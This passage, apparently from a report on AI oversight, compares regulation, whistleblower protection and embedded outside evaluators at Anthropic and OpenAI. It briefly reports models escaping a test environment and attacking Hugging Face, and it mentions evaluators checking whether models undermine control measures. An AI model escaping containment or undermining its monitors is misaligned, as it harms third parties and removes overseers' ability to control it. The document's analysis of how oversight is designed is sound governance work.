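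The referral agent might not count as high-risk. The annex lists systems for triaging emergency patients, but the agent sorts ordinary referrals. It could still count as high-risk, either as a regulated medical device or because a public hospital uses it to decide who gets care. The Act wouldn't help an engineer at a military command, because it exempts AI used only for military purposes.

### Chief AI officers in US agencies

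The main federal guidance is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, the agency has to test it and write an impact assessment, which includes a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system. Once the system is in use, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal. If a high-impact use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop it. A federal veterans' hospital using the referral agent would probably have to comply, but a private hospital would not.

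The chief AI officer can waive a safety practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or get in the way of critical operations. The agency has to report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary. When the White House released the memo, it described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The same person is supposed to speed up adoption and decide when the agency may skip a safety practice, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a reason not to combine those tasks. The independent reviewer is closer to embedded safety staff, but only has to review the system before launch, and the referral agent's downgrading appeared after launch.

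The memo doesn't cover national security systems, such as the classified networks where the military uses OpenAI's models.

### Who the whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A hospital that only buys access to a model has no duties under these laws.

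SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. How far this reaches depends on who employs the person:

- The hospital's own specialist isn't covered, because the hospital isn't a developer of advanced models.
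- An engineer whom OpenAI or Anthropic places at the hospital is covered only if the job includes managing those risks. The forward-deployed engineering posts described earlier are mostly about adoption, so they probably don't qualify.
- An engineer from the software firm that built the referral product isn't covered unless that firm also trains advanced models.

Even a covered engineer would have trouble using SB 53 to report the referral agent. The report must concern a violation of the law by the developer or a danger from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Misgrading a few heart patients a week would fall far short of that.

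The RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower section. Illinois's law also regulates large developers, so an Illinois hospital employee would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Older laws may protect the hospital's specialist better. California protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, and separately protects hospital workers who report unsafe care. New York protects employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial danger to public health. None of these laws requires 50 victims. But they mostly cover reports to managers or authorities, and a specialist who published the hospital's logs could still face dismissal or a lawsuit.

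When an engineer works for a vendor, the general laws mainly restrain the vendor, and the hospital can still ask for someone else. OpenAI has a policy against retaliation and an anonymous hotline, and tells employees they may report to government agencies. But its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible violations reported through the hotline, so the hospital might never learn that an engineer had raised a concern about its referral agent.

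EU protection is broader. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and the directive covers employees, self-employed contractors and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report. The Act's general start date of August 2, 2026, did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, so this protection already applies. But Article 26 doesn't bind hospitals until December 2027, so until then a hospital's specialist has little to report under the Act.

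### METR's access at Anthropic

Developers began to offer on-site access to outside evaluators after an incident in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

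Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team. According to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see and has to approve what they publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require them to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it makes the final decision on what falls into those categories, but evaluators can say publicly whether they think a removal was justified. METR is in the top tier, which has the same publication rights as the middle tier and the widest access.

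Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the design of its models. Without customer data, METR's team can't investigate what a model did at a hospital, so it couldn't find the downgraded referrals. Its access is a useful example of how to write terms for independent staff, but staff with that access can't do the hospital specialist's job.

In the following weeks, METR published two major assessments that it had started before the October announcement. The first reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, although METR wrote that the report's methods might not reliably detect a high risk.

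The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this one, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect information that could help competitors.

Anthropic therefore used its powers more in the case where they were weaker. The most likely reason is that this case concerned how a company speeds up its research, and those details are commercially valuable. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows.

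METR also used its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are narrower. Each of the four assessors examines a particular topic. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says the lab's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

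Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a large gap because the July incident involved OpenAI's internal testing. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

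Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the measures meant to keep them under control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

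The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumors and misunderstandings out of the reports. But if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, and no record of this existed, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then publish only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

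The two other agreements differ in purpose. METR is examining OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an assessor has a conflict of interest if its client might buy it.

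OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may deter employees with bad news. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects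 to deepen the relationships over time.

### The powers compared

The table adds the US nuclear regulator's resident inspectors as a benchmark. Federal rules give them the same access to a plant as its regular employees.

| Post | Employer | Data access | Stop authority | Right to publish | Who can end the post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital's AI specialist | Hospital | Whatever the hospital grants | Whatever the hospital grants | With the hospital's consent; some reports to authorities have legal protection | Hospital |
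| Vendor's engineer at a customer | Vendor | Whatever the customer's contract allows | None in the postings described earlier | With the vendor's consent, and usually the customer's | Vendor or customer |
| Federal chief AI officer | Agency | The agency's AI uses, except national security systems | The agency must stop uses that break the rules, but the officer can waive the rules | The agency publishes summaries of waivers | Agency |
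| OpenAI's engineers at the Pentagon | OpenAI | Not public | Not public | Not public, and secrecy laws apply | OpenAI or the Pentagon |
| METR's team at Anthropic | METR | Like an employee's, without customer data and a few other categories | None announced | Yes, with redactions in set categories | METR, and in practice Anthropic |
| Apollo Research's team at OpenAI | Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | None announced | Two reports, with redactions and limits on quoting employees | Planned end after four months |
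| Transluce's team at OpenAI | Transluce | A few models and selected tests | None announced | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Planned end after six weeks |
| Nuclear resident inspector | Regulator | Like a plant employee's | The regulator can order a shutdown | The regulator publishes inspection reports | Regulator |

The last column covers the main objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which is that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take back. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which include an enforceable contract. But Anthropic still describes the arrangement as voluntary, whereas a nuclear plant can't choose to remove its inspectors.

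No one in the AI posts has a publicly confirmed right to halt a system on their own judgment. Transluce comes closest, though indirectly, because its full report goes to a committee that can supposedly stop OpenAI from releasing a model, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

### Which terms address which incentives

METR and Transluce take no payment from the developers they assess, although they accept free computing. Refusing payment removes the pressure that the Gujarat auditors felt when factories paid them. In the long term, Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, much like the Gujarat trial's central fund. Neither exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work.

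Unpaid evaluators can still depend on the developer for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes its first report. OpenAI could have reduced this pressure by committing to the larger assessment at the start. Similarly, a hospital could give its specialist a fixed term of two or three years, which would make it harder to dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

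The right to disclose redactions makes hiding a fault less attractive, because readers learn that something is missing. It works less well if the developer also redacts many harmless details, since readers can't tell which removals matter. Giving a board committee an unredacted copy partly solves this. The hospital equivalent would be to send the specialist's findings to the board unedited, with a list of the data that managers refused to provide. But neither the hospital's board nor the committee that receives Transluce's full report is an outside check, since that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance and the board is part of the hospital's.

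These terms do little to address friendship or a shared outlook. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify many of the METR staff under the rules for financial auditors. The conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in OpenAI's protocols should limit the influence of career hopes more than that of existing friendships. Transluce's six weeks leave little time to form new friendships, but also little time to learn how the company works. The nuclear regulator faces the same trade-off when it rotates its inspectors.

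### Costs in confidentiality, speed and money

Every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, a stolen access key in March and an attempt in May to reach its internal data. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Anthropic isolates the METR team from the rest of METR and does not share its models' design with evaluators, partly because they also work with competitors. A hospital specialist who shared notes with other hospitals would need similar rules for patient records.

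Complying with confidentiality rules also takes time. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* require a subcontractor to submit a data handling plan at least 15 days before it stores or processes customer data on its own systems. In the detection-lag example, the hospital's specialist took an average of 17 days to find the bad urgency grades. A similar wait before starting could nearly double that lag. The hospital can avoid this delay by approving the specialist's access before the agent goes live.

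Delaying publication is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it can be harmful for an ordinary fault. Suppose one hospital finds that the referral agent misgrades one patient a day, and the vendor gets 30 days to fix this before anyone else is told. If 19 other hospitals have the same fault and no specialist, they will misgrade about 570 patients in that time. A better contract would let the vendor delay the public report but require it to warn other customers within a day.

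The assessments take a lot of skilled work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic's progress took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a working year for one person. If all six people on Apollo's team are full-time, they would put in about two person-years over its four months. Few hospitals could pay for that on top of their own specialist. Twenty hospitals using the same agent could share the cost of an assessment the size of Apollo's, each paying for about five weeks of an assessor's time.
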